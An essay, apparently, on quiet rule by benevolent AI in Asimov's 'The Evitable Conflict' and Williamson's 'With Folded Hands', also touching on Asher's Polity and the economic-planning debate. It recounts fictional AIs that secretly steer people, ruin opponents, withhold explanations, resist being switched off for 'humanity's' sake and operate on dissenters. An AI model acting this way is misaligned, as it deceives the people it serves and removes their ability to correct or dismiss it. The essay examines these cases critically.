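# Quiet Rule by Benevolent AI in Isaac Asimov's Robot Stories and Neal Asher's Polity

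## Robots that serve, robots that smother: the background to 1950

The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov (American, 1920–1992) and Neal Asher (English, born 1961) both imagined futures in which well-meaning artificial intelligences govern humans after coming to power without a war. Unlike stories about cruel machines, theirs raise the question of whether people still govern themselves under a kind and competent ruler that they did not choose or do not know about.

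A small case of quiet rule appears in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's 1950 collection *I, Robot*. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the Mexican Canal, takes his figures from one of the Machines, the four giant computers that direct the world economy. Part of the canal caves in, killing nobody but delaying the work by two months. When officials put his data through the Machine again, they get a different answer from the one he used, which took no account of heavy rain. Villafranca protests that he followed the Machine faithfully and that it gave a different answer the first time. His superiors offer him a lower post, and he quits. He also belongs to a society that opposes the Machines. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, infers that the Machine arranged his fall for that reason, because it judged that humanity needs the Machines. Calvin admits she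 is guessing. If she is right, the Machine removed Villafranca from his position for the good of humanity, without doing him great injury or telling him what it had done.

Asimov wrote a second, much larger government of this kind in his later novels. In them, the robot Daneel Olivaw secretly guides the history of the Galaxy for some twenty thousand years under the Zeroth Law, which puts humanity ahead of any single human. Asher's version is the Polity, an interstellar society whose AIs replaced human governments in a gradual, nearly bloodless takeover called the Quiet War. The AIs have ruled openly ever since, led by one named Earth Central.

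Asimov's two governments grew out of rules that he first wrote for much humbler machines.

### The Three Laws of Robotics

When Asimov began to write, most robot stories were about someone who makes an artificial being that then destroys its maker. The main model was Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) supplied the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, and told of factory-made artificial workers who rebel and wipe out humanity. Asimov read the magazine versions of this story in the 1930s and grew tired of them. He called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. He argued that knowledge can be dangerous, but that people don't respond by giving it up. They put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, and a sensible manufacturer would likewise build safeguards into a robot. In a passage quoted in Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*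 (1993), he described his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

This is a little unfair to Shelley, whose creature turns to murder only after its maker has run away from it. The essayist William Stoddard, in *Perfect Servants* (2006), also points out that Shelley's creature and Čapek's robots were manufactured living organisms rather than machines.

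Asimov's safeguard was the Three Laws of Robotics. He worked them out in 1940 with John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, and first set them out in print in the story "Runaround" (1942). In substance they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, and may not stand by while a human being comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except an order that would break the First Law.
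3. A robot must protect itself, except where doing so would break the First or Second Law.

The ranking of the Laws determines what a robot does when they conflict. A robot ordered to commit murder refuses, because the First Law overrides the Second. If only a robot can pull a child out of a fire, it goes in even though it will burn. The ranking also holds when the person giving the order is the one at risk, so a robot must protect people who don't want protection. Clarke notes, for example, that the First Law stops a robot from helping with a suicide.

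Asimov's robots think with a positronic brain, a fictional device of platinum and iridium. The Laws are built into its design, rather than stored as instructions that a robot could look up and ignore. A robot in good working order cannot even intend to break the First Law. Asimov said little about how circuitry could represent an idea like harm, and many of his plots arise from that difficulty.

Clarke treats the stories as thought experiments in engineering and collects examples from them. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a small girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. He has to weigh one harm against another, although the First Law doesn't specify how. In another early story, a mind-reading robot notices that the truth hurts people's feelings. It counts this as injury, so it obeys the First Law by telling everyone what they want to hear,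 even when that means lying.

### Jack Williamson's humanoids

Campbell's magazine, *Astounding Science Fiction*, also published the best-known reply to Asimov, "With Folded Hands" by the American writer Jack Williamson (1908–2006), in its July 1947 issue. Sam Moskowitz later reprinted the story in *Doorway Into Time*.

Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids that splash the soup in the small town of Two Rivers. On his way home one afternoon, he finds a new shop where small black humanoids sell others like themselves. Each wears a name plate with their Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." A single brain, the Central, operates all the humanoids as one mind from a planet more than a hundred light-years away.

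The humanoids take over the town without breaking a law. Every household gets a free trial, and anyone who wants the full service must sign over all their property. Most people do so gladly. One of Underhill's own salesmen resigns because his new humanoid told him he no longer needs to work. Underhill refuses to sign. "You have no choice, really," a humanoid tells him. The bank, which now holds a large humanoid deposit, demands that he repay his debts in full. Humanoids soon staff the bank and file for his bankruptcy. The case goes through quickly because every judge and attorney has a humanoid assistant. Nobody strikes or threatens Underhill, and the court leaves him his house and car.

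His wife, Aurora, has meanwhile accepted the free trial, and at first she is delighted. The humanoid cooks, cleans, does her hair and adds a storey to the house while the family sleeps. Then it begins to guard them from harm. It won't let Aurora cook, because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. The humanoids take away her needlework and her car keys, then her novels, because the characters are unhappy and in danger. They take her sweets too, because the slightest extra weight shortens life. They take her son's football and skates, and think even wooden blocks are too hard for him. Her daughter, who had hoped to be a great musician, gives up the violin although nobody has forbidden it, because the humanoids who teach her play so well that she sees no use in trying.

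Underhill learns the humanoids' origin when Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, confesses to having invented them. Sledge's research had made possible a war that ruined his home planet. He had lost faith in human beings and wanted machines that no general or politician could misuse, so he designed the Central to resist all human interference. He was slow to see the consequences. His doubts began when a stranger broke into his office to kill him. The humanoids then told Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the Prime Directive. They operated on the stranger, who woke with a silly grin and whispered that he liked them. Sledge toured the planet and found people sitting idle in luxury. The humanoids had forbidden most active sports, as well as science, because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They had also put every means of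 suicide out of reach. When Sledge tried to rewrite the Directive, they overpowered him and sent him away.

In the flat over Underhill's garage, the two men build a weapon to destroy the Central. It fails. The humanoids knew about it all along and let Sledge finish it because they wanted the energy source inside. Sledge collapses and accepts their care. Underhill visits him in hospital the next day and finds him pink and cheerful, with his head bandaged. A humanoid explains that Sledge had a brain tumour, which gave him the delusion that he had created the humanoids and disliked the Prime Directive. Underhill knows this is a lie. On the drive home he hurriedly assures the humanoid at the wheel that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation, and folds his hands on his knees because there is nothing left for him to do.

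### What counts as harm

Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, describes Williamson's story as a look at Asimov's kindly robots from a different angle. Williamson had not gone back to the monster that kills its maker. The novelist David Brin, in *Jack Williamson*, finds the story chilling because the humanoids betray people by doing exactly what people told them to do.

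The two codes are close, and Stoddard finds the same basic assumptions in both. Williamson's motto has no clause about self-preservation, but the humanoids preserve themselves anyway, since a wrecked humanoid cannot guard anyone. One of them tells Underhill that they cannot injure a human being except to prevent a greater injury to somebody else, which is the same exception Robbie has.

Yet Asimov's robots serve people while Williamson's humanoids confine them, and most of the difference seems to come from the word "harm", which neither code defines. Asimov's early robots usually take harm to be something close at hand and likely, such as an oncoming tractor. The humanoids count every chance of injury over a whole lifetime, however slight, so they treat even a kitchen knife or a piece of candy as a harm. The First Law does not exclude their interpretation. It forbids a robot to let a human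 come to harm through inaction, and under that interpretation, leaving a knife in the drawer is inaction. The owner cannot order the robot to stop, because the First Law takes priority over obedience.

The humanoids also don't count a girl's lost ambition or a life without any purpose as an injury. They do recognize unhappiness, but they treat it as an illness and operate. This destroys what might have been the best available evidence that the Prime Directive was hurting people.

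A second difference, which can be missed when comparing the two wordings, is whether people can get rid of the robots. Clarke reads the Second Law as apparently obliging a robot to let people dismantle it if they order it to. Sledge deliberately removed that option when he built the Central. An owner can send an overprotective robot back to the factory like any faulty appliance, but nobody can send the humanoids back, which makes them a government.

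Stoddard takes the political comparison further by reading both writers' machines as pictures of the modern state. Asimov's robots resemble public agencies as liberals of the 1940s saw them, obedient and useful, while the humanoids resemble economic regulation as conservatives saw it, always citing the public welfare as a reason to remove choices. This reading suits the property transfers very well, but Williamson explained the story differently. In Larry McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), he recalled writing it just after the war, with the atomic bomb in mind and the idea that inventions made with the best intentions might end in disaster. His notes gave the theme as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". Much later he also recognised in it his early childhood on a remote ranch, among overprotective adults whom he could not hate because he loved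 them.

### Four questions about self-government

Many readers will feel that something has gone wrong in Two Rivers well before they hear of any surgery. It is hard to say what, if the only measures are safety, health and comfort, since the humanoids improve all three. Self-government is a different measure. As the term is used here, it comes down to four questions that one can ask about any ruler, human or artificial:

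1. Can people find out who decides?
2. Did they agree to the arrangement?
3. Can they challenge the rulers and remove them?
4. Do their own choices still settle how they live together?

A "yes" to one of these questions does not guarantee a "yes" to the next. People in a colony may know the governor's name but be unable to dismiss him. A nation can vote a dictator into office and never get another vote. Voters who remove a minister gain very little if an adviser they have never heard of was making the decisions. A town may elect and dismiss its council every few years while the owner of the only local mine decides whether the town has jobs, houses or a school.

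Agreement and the fourth question need the most care. People who do not complain have not necessarily agreed, particularly if refusing would have meant losing everything or changed nothing. The fourth question concerns what a society decides in common, such as its laws, its economy, and whether it goes to war, so the freedom to choose one's own dinner is not enough. Ordinary human states fall short on all four questions, and few of their citizens ever formally agreed to be governed, so it is fairer to compare an AI government with those states than with an ideal republic.

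It also matters whether the governed know that an AI is governing them. *Hidden rule* is government by AI that the governed do not know about, so they cannot agree to it or vote against it. *Accepted rule* is government by AI that they know about and mostly do not oppose. "Accepted" is weaker than "agreed", because people may put up with a ruler only because they can picture no alternative. Asimov's Machines and Daneel are cases of hidden rule, and Asher's Polity is a case of accepted rule. The Machines' rule is only partly hidden, however. Everyone on Asimov's Earth knows that the Machines calculate what the economy should do, but people do not know that the Machines may also be deciding who runs it.

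## How the Machines govern in "The Evitable Conflict", 1950

"The Evitable Conflict", first published in the June 1950 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, is mostly a fireside conversation. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors in the running of the world economy and asks Susan Calvin whether the Machines could be going wrong. They consider the possible causes one at a time, and Calvin finally argues that the Machines are making the errors on purpose.

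### The world of 2052

Asimov sets the conversation in 2052, when four Regions have replaced the nations. The Regions formed a federation in 2044, with Byerley in New York as its first Co-ordinator, and each has its own Machine and a human Vice-Co-ordinator. More than half of the Earth's 3.3 billion people live in the Eastern Region, which feeds them largely on vat-grown yeast flavoured like beefsteak or ice cream. The Northern Region, with 800 million people, joins North America above the Rio Grande to the former Soviet Union, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and is still the richest. The Tropic Region covers most of South America and Africa, with 500 million people and a new capital in Nigeria. Europe has 300 million people, and its population is shrinking.

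In *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, Reger (2025) links this map to the years when Asimov drew it, just after the founding of the United Nations. Reger also quotes a 1987 editorial in which Asimov, who still believed in large governments, wrote that someone would govern him in any case and that he preferred a distant bureaucrat to the neighbourhood bully.

Byerley explains the story's title with a short history of war. Each age, he says, had a conflict that looked inevitable: between the royal houses of Europe, then between Catholics and Protestants, then between empires, and finally between the followers of Adam Smith and those of Karl Marx. Fighting settled none of them. Each faded when economic and social conditions changed, and a new one replaced it. Robots and space travel made the last of these conflicts out of date, but a world economy run on robot labour could easily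 have caused a new one. The Machines exist to prevent that. They work out what every industry should produce, so the world has no unemployment, shortages or famine. It hardly matters any more who owns a factory, because any sensible owner would run it as the Machine directs.

Officially, the Machines only give advice, and Byerley says that a Machine has no means of making anyone obey it. But the people who receive the advice have more or less stopped deciding anything. Ching Hso-lin, who is responsible for the economy of the whole Eastern Region, calls his job largely a sinecure and says that the Machine does all the work. Madame Szegeczowska in Europe finds her post easy because not much is expected of her. Lincoln Ngoma in the Tropics says that his people feed the Machine data and do what it says, then insists that it is a labour-saving device they could do without.

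Only Hiram Mackenzie, in the North, makes a serious case that humans still have work to do. His example is the cotton buyer, who pulls a tuft from a bale, feels it, listens to it crackle, perhaps touches it with his tongue, and names its grade. No chemist knows exactly what the buyer is testing, and the buyer can't explain it either, so nobody can give the Machine the data. Mackenzie concludes that people must keep finding new facts and thinking of good questions, which is important work but closer to research than to ruling.

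### The Co-ordinator who may be a robot

Byerley himself may not be human. Asimov introduced him in "Evidence" (1946) as a lawyer running for mayor. A rival politician, Francis Quinn, learns that nobody has ever seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep. Quinn comes to believe that the real Byerley lost his legs, face and voice in a car accident, then built a robot double to live the life he no longer could. The law forbids robots on inhabited worlds, so proof that Byerley is a robot would end his career.

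Calvin, whom Quinn draws into the affair, points out that Byerley's behaviour could prove he is human but could never prove he is a robot. Breaking one of the Three Laws of Robotics would show that he is human, but if he keeps them all he may be either a robot or a very good man, because decent people also avoid hurting others, respect authority and look after themselves. He eats an apple that she hands him, but this doesn't prove he is human, since a builder who could imitate human skin would also have included a stomach. He refuses an X-ray, citing his right to privacy.

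The question of whether Byerley is a robot seems settled when a heckler at a public meeting dares Byerley to hit him and Byerley knocks him down. Calvin tells the press that Byerley is human, and he wins the election. He later admits to her that his own staff spread the rumour that he could not hit a man, so that someone would challenge him. Calvin replies that a robot could hit a man if that man were also a robot, but she never proves that the heckler was one. Years later she says she thinks Byerley was a robot, but he had his body atomised when he died, so nobody will ever know.

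If Calvin is right that Byerley is a robot, the voters chose their mayor freely and could have dismissed him, but a staged act had misled them about what they most wanted to know, whether he was human. Calvin would not have minded. She tells Byerley that a robot would make the best possible official because it could not be cruel or corrupt. It would also step down after a decent term, she says, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. In "The Evitable Conflict", published four years after "Evidence", she gives nearly the same reason for the Machines' silence.

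### Four small faults

When Calvin arrives, Byerley is worried about four problems. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 long tons. The Mexican Canal, where Villafranca was the engineer, is two months behind schedule. The mercury mines at Almaden, Spain, have been producing too little since the spring, and the Hydroponics yeast plant at Tientsin, China, has been laying men off.

None of these does much damage. The surplus steel would not cover more than a few days of world demand, and the men at Tientsin have mostly moved to other work or to a new plant in Ceylon. Ching explains the layoffs by saying that tastes in yeast change and the Machine can't predict every fashion perfectly. He also tells Byerley that waste in the Eastern Region's production is less than a tenth of one per cent, which he finds reassuring. Byerley answers that it was nearer to a thousandth of one per cent in the Machine's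 first years, so it may have grown almost a hundredfold. Ching attributes this to the size of the yeast industry, which is twenty times larger than it was before the Machine.

Byerley worries because the Machines are supposed to make no errors. Peace depends on everyone's confidence that the Machines' answers are the best available. He fears that if they have started to fail, the old cycle of wars will begin again.

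### Broken Machines and bad data

The obvious suspicion is that a Machine has broken down. All four have been giving imperfect results, but Calvin notes that this doesn't show how many are at fault, because each Machine uses the others' results as data and would pass on any mistake. Byerley has already asked Vincent Silver, the research director of the company that builds robots, to have the circuits checked. Silver said no human could do it. A team of mathematicians spent years designing a positronic brain that could help with the same kind of mathematics. That brain helped them design a more complicated one, which helped with the next, and the tenth such step produced the Machines.

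Silver is nevertheless sure that the Machines are sound, because they correct themselves. His confidence comes from the theory of their design, but no one can confirm that they are sound by inspecting them. Byerley accepts Silver's assurance because he has no better expert to consult, and all of the later argument depends on it.

The next suspicion is that somebody has been feeding the Machines false figures, but Mackenzie explains why this would fail. A Machine judges each new fact by whether it fits the rest of its data. If told to plan farming around an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa, it would refuse to answer, because years of other data make that figure almost impossible. To deceive it, a person would need a set of false facts that agreed with one another and with the rest of the world's records, which Mackenzie thinks is beyond human ability, or very nearly.

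His argument covers false data but not missing data, which causes at least one failure in the story. Ngoma remembers a labour shortage in Mexico caused by having too few women near the works, a factor nobody had thought to tell the Machine about. Mackenzie's cotton buyers also have knowledge that never reaches the Machines. Silver considered whether the Machine had too little data to explain the steel surplus, but judged this unlikely. Byerley and Calvin don't ask the same question about the other cases, so an unintentional mistake caused by missing data remains possible throughout.

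### The Society for Humanity

Byerley has a third explanation, that the Machines give correct answers and people ignore them. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines that grew out of an older campaign against robots. Its members believe the Machines destroy human initiative. The members are few, but they include factory heads and directors of large companies, who resent being the Machine's "office-boy". Ngoma thinks them harmless crackpots, and Mackenzie says they would have opposed the invention of writing.

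The Society's members look like conspirators to Byerley. They include five directors of World Steel, Villafranca, and at least one of the men involved with Consolidated Cinnabar, the Northern company that controls the Almaden mines. Madame Szegeczowska has already wondered aloud whether that company's board consults its Machine at all. Byerley supposes that the members are disobeying the Machines on purpose to cause confusion. If the public then lost faith in the Machines and abandoned them, strong men could compete for power again.

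Byerley plans to outlaw the Society for Humanity, remove its members from every responsible post, and make all future applicants for executive and technical jobs swear that they don't belong to it. He concedes this would mean giving up some basic civil liberties.

### The correction for disobedience

Calvin tells him that he has the wrong culprit, because nobody can successfully disobey a Machine. Whatever an executive does with the Machine's advice becomes part of the data for the next problem, so the Machine learns how much and in which direction he tends to disobey. It can then slant its next answer so that his disobedience leads to the right result.

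For example, suppose the world needs 200,000 tons of steel from a director who always makes 10 per cent more than the Machine advises. (These figures are invented, apart from the surplus.) The Machine divides 200,000 by 1.1 and advises 181,818 tons. The director adds his usual tenth, believes he has made up his own mind, and produces almost exactly 200,000 tons.

If the Machine advises 200,000 instead, he makes 220,000, and the surplus is exactly 20,000 tons. A Machine that had never dealt with him might do this by mistake, but one that knows his habit has chosen the surplus. An auditor would see that the advice matched what the world needed and would blame the director, who did disobey.

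Real designers of decision software face the harmless half of this problem. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, studied how an algorithm should advise a person, such as a doctor, who follows it only part of the time. They describe the person's actual conduct as a mixture:

actual conduct = θ × the advice + (1 − θ) × the person's old habit

Here θ (theta) is a number from 0, for someone who never follows the advice, to 1, for someone who always does. The usual method recommends the decision that would be best if the person carried it out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead look for the advice that gives the best result after the mixing, and they prove that a computer can find it efficiently. They also show that even rare departures from advice that assumes full obedience can lead to far worse results than either the algorithm or the old habit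 alone.

The formula also shows where Calvin goes too far. If θ is 0, the advice drops out of the formula, and a director who throws the Machine's letters away unread can't be steered by their contents. Erratic people are also hard to steer. If the steel director follows the advice in a random half of the months and makes his customary 220,000 tons in the others, the Machine can get the average right by advising 180,000, but every month will be 20,000 tons too high or too low. The Machine also has no record to work from the first time anyone disobeys.

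This weakens her reasoning more than her conclusion. The Machines also advise every other steelmaker and every buyer of steel, so they could make up for one stubborn director by asking his competitors to produce less. If a surplus still lasts for months, it is fair to suspect that the Machines have decided to leave it there.

### Who loses, and how

Calvin points out to Byerley that the supposed saboteurs have all suffered from their sabotage. He had assumed this was the result of ignoring good advice. She thinks their losses are the purpose of the errors. One of them, Rama Vrasayana, was not on Byerley's original list. Ching had mentioned him as a curiosity, and Byerley then found that he too was a member of the Society for Humanity.

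| Who loses | Tie to the Society | What happens | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rama Vrasayana, head of an iodine plant in the Eastern Region | Member | His plant goes into receivership, and he takes a lesser job with a rival | The Machine lets a more efficient plant open in the same city and never warns him to modernise or merge |
| Francisco Villafranca, canal engineer | Member | He loses charge of the canal after a cave-in, and quits | By his own account, the Machine's answer had changed when officials checked it |
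| Consolidated Cinnabar, the company controlling the Almaden mines | At least one of the men concerned is a member | Output falls, and the company is selling out to a group of Spaniards | Never stated |
| The directors of World Steel | Five are members | The company overproduces, and Calvin expects the directors to lose their grip on the industry | Never stated |

The iodine plant is the clearest case. Ching says that one of the Machine's chief functions is to distribute factories so that they don't crowd one another, and he is surprised that Vrasayana got no warning. Deseret News (2026) retells the story with the Machines giving bad instructions to weaken their opponents. That may be what happened at the canal, if Villafranca is telling the truth, but Vrasayana was given no bad instruction. The Machine approved a better factory, as it should have, but gave no warning of what would follow.

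In each case people carry out the removal themselves, for reasons that seem good to them. The rival plant wins because its process is more efficient. Villafranca's superiors demote him for an engineering mistake because discipline requires it, and the Spanish buyers are glad to have a local mine back from Northerners. None of them needs to know what the Machine intends, so a detective would find no plot.

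The evidence for a pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. Byerley looked for Society members among people who had failed. He did not count members whose businesses were thriving, or failures among people with no connection to the Society. Asimov also does not connect any member with the layoffs at Tientsin, one of the four troubles that started the inquiry, and Calvin leaves them out of her explanation. If the Machine did cause the layoffs, a few thousand workers temporarily lost their jobs even though they had not opposed anyone.

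Clarke explains the errors differently, as a kind of artificial stupidity that the Machines use to encourage people to think that robots are fallible and that humans still have a part to play. Calvin doesn't suggest this, and it would be risky, since the errors make Byerley fear that the whole system is about to collapse. And at the canal, the Machine's second answer makes the engineer look fallible and the Machine look right.

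Stoddard reads the story as a defence of economic planning in which the plan's rich opponents are parasites whom the Machines humanely neutralise. The Society's members are indeed businessmen who want to make their own decisions, and the officials show them little sympathy. But Byerley, even while planning to ban them, describes them as men who feel strong enough to decide for themselves what is best for themselves, which is close to what many people mean by freedom. Their home Region also includes the former Soviet Union, so they do not simply represent the free market.

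### From a human being to humanity

Calvin still has to explain how a robot could do any of this. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, and Vrasayana has lost his factory. Her answer is that the Machines don't work for any particular person. They work for everybody, and for them the First Law therefore means that no Machine may harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm through inaction. (Asimov named this rule the Zeroth Law only in 1985.)

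Calvin then asks Byerley what harms humanity most, and they agree that it is economic disruption. When she asks what is most likely to cause it in future, he reluctantly answers that it would be the destruction of the Machines. To protect humanity, a Machine must therefore protect itself first. The Society threatens the Machines, so they weaken it. Even so, Calvin says that a Machine can harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number. This is why Vrasayana ends up with a worse job instead of none.

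An earlier story, "Evidence", had already raised the idea that a robot might hurt one person to protect many. In it, Calvin argued that a robot would kill a madman who was about to burn down an occupied house if it could find no other way to stop him, though the conflict might drive the robot mad afterwards. That robot can see both the madman and the people in the house, whereas the Machines act on a forecast that a few resentful executives would cause the Machines to be abandoned, and that worldwide disorder would follow. Nobody can check the forecast, and if the Machines succeed, no later event will show whether it was right.

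The new reading also changes the order of the Laws. In an ordinary robot, self-protection comes third, below obedience. The Machines protect themselves for humanity's sake, so their survival falls under the First Law and outranks any human order. Like Williamson's humanoids, they therefore cannot be recalled. If all of mankind voted to switch the Machines off, then on Calvin's account they would have to treat the vote as a danger to mankind and try to stop it from taking effect. Nobody in the story proposes such a vote, and the Machines seem to be making sure that nobody influential ever will.

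### "The matter admits of no explanation"

Before he consulted Calvin, Byerley had asked a Machine directly. In strict secrecy, he and Silver gave it the original data on steel, its answer and the news of the surplus, and asked it to explain the discrepancy. It replied only, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Silver thinks the First Law might be preventing the Machine from answering, because the data implied that the Machine could harm a human being. Calvin reads the wording more closely and takes it to mean that the Machine refused to admit an explanation because people would be worse off for having it. The Machine did not claim that there was no explanation, or that it couldn't find one.

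Calvin's first reason is that people would be unhappy, and their pride would suffer, if they learned that the Machines were shaping the future as a whole as well as answering questions. A Machine must not make people unhappy. The mind-reading robot in Asimov's earlier story told a handful of people comforting lies on the same principle. Her second reason is that the Machines may be leading mankind towards a way of life that would be better for it but that it would dislike at first sight, and people who saw this coming would fight it. When Byerley objects that mankind has then lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never really had one.

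A government could excuse almost any secret as a way to avoid making people unhappy, since almost anything it might wish to hide would upset somebody. A ruler allowed to conceal whatever would distress people can hide its mistakes as well as its plans, and the people it governs cannot tell which it is hiding.

Calvin calls her theory a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Reger writes that she uncovers a plot by the Machines, which is more than she claims. She was even less confident earlier in the evening. She told Byerley then that the Machines were so specialised that the Laws had little room to interact in them, and that her usual way of analysing robots was practically useless. By the end she is analysing them in exactly that way, without saying what changed her mind. The odd silence over Vrasayana's factory, the number of Society members among the losers, and the Machine's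 peculiar choice of words all support her theory. The chance that the Machines sometimes lack a fact they need, as they did in Mexico, counts against it.

Calvin makes one prediction that Byerley could test. She says that if he tries to outlaw the Society, he will run into trouble at every turn and fail. She doesn't explain why the Machines would protect their enemies from him. Perhaps his ban would hurt more people than the Machines think necessary, since it would remove every member from any responsible post, while the Machines have only reduced the control of a few who had real power. The story ends before Byerley can try.

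Byerley's plan would have done much more harm than the Machines' method, but he would have had to take it to the Congress, where its opponents could speak against it. The people he dismissed would also have known who had dismissed them and why, while Vrasayana knows only that a better factory opened in his city.

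## Susan Calvin's defence of the Machines and the objections to it

When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin agrees that the Machines have taken charge but denies that mankind has lost anything. Her argument has four steps:

1. Humanity never had a say in its future. It was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it did not understand, of the climate, and of the fortunes of war.
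2. The Machines understand these forces.
3. The First Law makes the Machines seek the good of humanity.
4. So humanity loses nothing when the Machines take charge, and it gains an end to war.

Ending war is a very large gain. Earlier ages could wait for their quarrels to fade, but Byerley points out that a world with atomic weapons might not survive the wait. If the Machines alone can prevent a final war, many people would accept their rule even if the rest of Calvin's argument were weak. But the planning that keeps the peace is public, and most people follow it willingly. Calvin also defends the way the Machines secretly steer people towards a future nobody has chosen, and for that she needs the first three steps of her argument.

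### Did humanity ever have a say?

The first step is partly true. Nobody voted for the Great Depression, and a conscript in 1914 had almost no influence on whether there was a war.

But people can learn about a force they do not understand, or respond to it. A farmer who cannot explain a drought can dig a well, store grain or move away. Asimov's own characters give examples. Ngoma boasts that the Tropics have wiped out the tsetse fly and the malaria mosquito and turned deserts into gardens. In Byerley's history of war, the struggle over colonies ended when the colonised peoples decided they could live perfectly well without Europe. People also built the Machines because they foresaw that a robot economy might cause new conflicts, and a species with no say in its future could not have done that.

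Calvin also treats the Machines as one more force like the weather, but unlike a drought, they notice resistance and act against it. She says that nobody can stop them, because they will deal with any opponent as they are dealing with the Society for Humanity. Her first step would also excuse almost any conqueror. The people of a colony did not control the rains or the world price of cotton before the conqueror arrived, but they still lost something when he closed their parliament.

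### What the Machines count as good

The third step depends on what "good" and "harm" mean, which Calvin and Byerley discuss only briefly. They agree that economic dislocation harms humanity most.

Europe shows how much this definition leaves out. Madame Szegeczowska says that the Machine's advice to her Region amounts to remaining an economic appendage of the North. She compares Europe to ancient Greece under Roman rule, which she calls "a sort of death, but it was restful". Europe no longer offers anything radically new to human culture, and many of its more energetic people leave for the Tropics. But it has no war or serious shortages, so by the agreed definition very little is wrong with it. Perhaps Europeans are content, but a Machine that looks only for economic dislocation would have no reason to find out.

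Calvin herself soon drops the definition. She wonders whether technical civilisation has caused more misery than it has removed. Perhaps people would be better off as farmers or herders, with less culture and a smaller population, or perhaps under complete urbanisation, a rigid caste system, or complete anarchy. She doesn't know which, but she thinks the Machines do, and that they are taking humanity there, "preferably without telling us".

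Any of these changes could cause an enormous economic dislocation, which she has just said the Machines must prevent. Neither of them mentions that, in the pastoral future, herds and small farms could hardly replace the yeast vats that feed the Eastern Region. Since the Machines presumably could not let people starve, they would have to shrink the population over generations by arranging for fewer births, and do this in secret as well.

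People who prefer a caste system have a different idea of a good life from people who prefer anarchy. A perfect forecaster could predict how many people would be hungry or miserable under each, but that would not settle how much misery is worth enduring to have no masters. Calvin treats the choice as a calculation too large for human beings. But the Machines' ability to decide where to put an iodine plant is poor evidence that they can judge which civilisation is best. Earlier in the evening, Calvin herself called their functions extremely limited, and Byerley said they were not the super-brains of the Sunday supplements.

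### The oath and the lost appeal

Byerley's plan for the Society at first looks worse than the Machines'. It relies on a loyalty oath, which American readers in 1950 knew from the campaign against Communists. Like other such oaths, it would punish people for belonging to an organisation, even if they had done nothing, and would catch harmless cranks along with the powerful.

But an engineer who refused the oath could go to court or to the newspapers, or campaign for Congress to repeal it. Villafranca tried to object, but the evidence against his calculations came from the Machine he was accusing, and his complaint made him look worse. Ngoma took it for an excuse. He thought a man who had made a mistake would naturally blame the Machine, especially if he belonged to the Society.

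The problem remains even if Calvin is right that the ban would fail. The Society's members would keep their civil liberties only because the Machines had overruled the elected Co-ordinator. No court or vote would have protected them, and the Machines could overrule him to the members' disadvantage the next time.

### Can a planner know enough?

The second step, that the Machines understand economic forces, concerns what economists call the socialist calculation debate, which had been going on for thirty years. As *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a state which owned all the factories and equipment would have no genuine market prices for them, so it could not allocate them efficiently. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set prices by trial and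 error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that if a planner had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be one of pure logic, but nobody ever has it all. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge, because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. Hayek would leave such decisions to the person on the spot and let prices supply the other information that person needs. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of users economise on tin without knowing why.

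Mackenzie's cotton buyers, who cannot explain how they grade a bale, have this kind of tacit knowledge. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's description of it: "we can know more than we can tell."

Still, the cotton is an easier case for a planner than it looks. The buyer can't explain his method, but he can report the grade, and for most purposes the grade is all the Machine needs. The labour shortage in Mexico is harder because nobody there realised the missing fact mattered, though anyone could have reported it.

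Lange returned to the debate in "The Computer and the Market" (1967). His answer to Hayek was now "so what's the trouble?", because he thought an electronic computer could solve the equations for a whole economy in less than a second. He described the market as an old-fashioned computing device that was slow and liable to swing between extremes. Its price changes also brought gains to some people and losses to others. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that the market would still have to confirm a computer's forecasts of what consumers wanted. But in 1945 Hayek had doubted that anyone could collect the right numbers to put into the equations, and faster computing does not answer that objection.

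*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) gives him some mathematical support. It compares markets, where people exchange messages over several rounds, with a planner who receives a single message from each person, all sent at the same time. In some situations the planner needs exponentially more information. Roughly, a problem that people could settle by exchanging 30 bits might require about a billion (2 to the power of 30) if they had to send everything at once. This counts against a planner who asks only once, but the Machines are in a better position because every executive's response to their advice becomes data for the next problem.

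The Machines also have a market to learn from. Firms in the story still compete, and buyers still pay more for some grades of cotton than for others. Asimov's world is therefore closer to the mixture that Lange described in 1967 than to an economy with no markets.

### Whether AI changes the answer

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that advanced AI weakens Hayek's case because it can process far more information than any human head office and can capture knowledge that people cannot put into words. A system trained on enough tufts of cotton and their grades, for instance, would not need the buyer to explain how he judges them.

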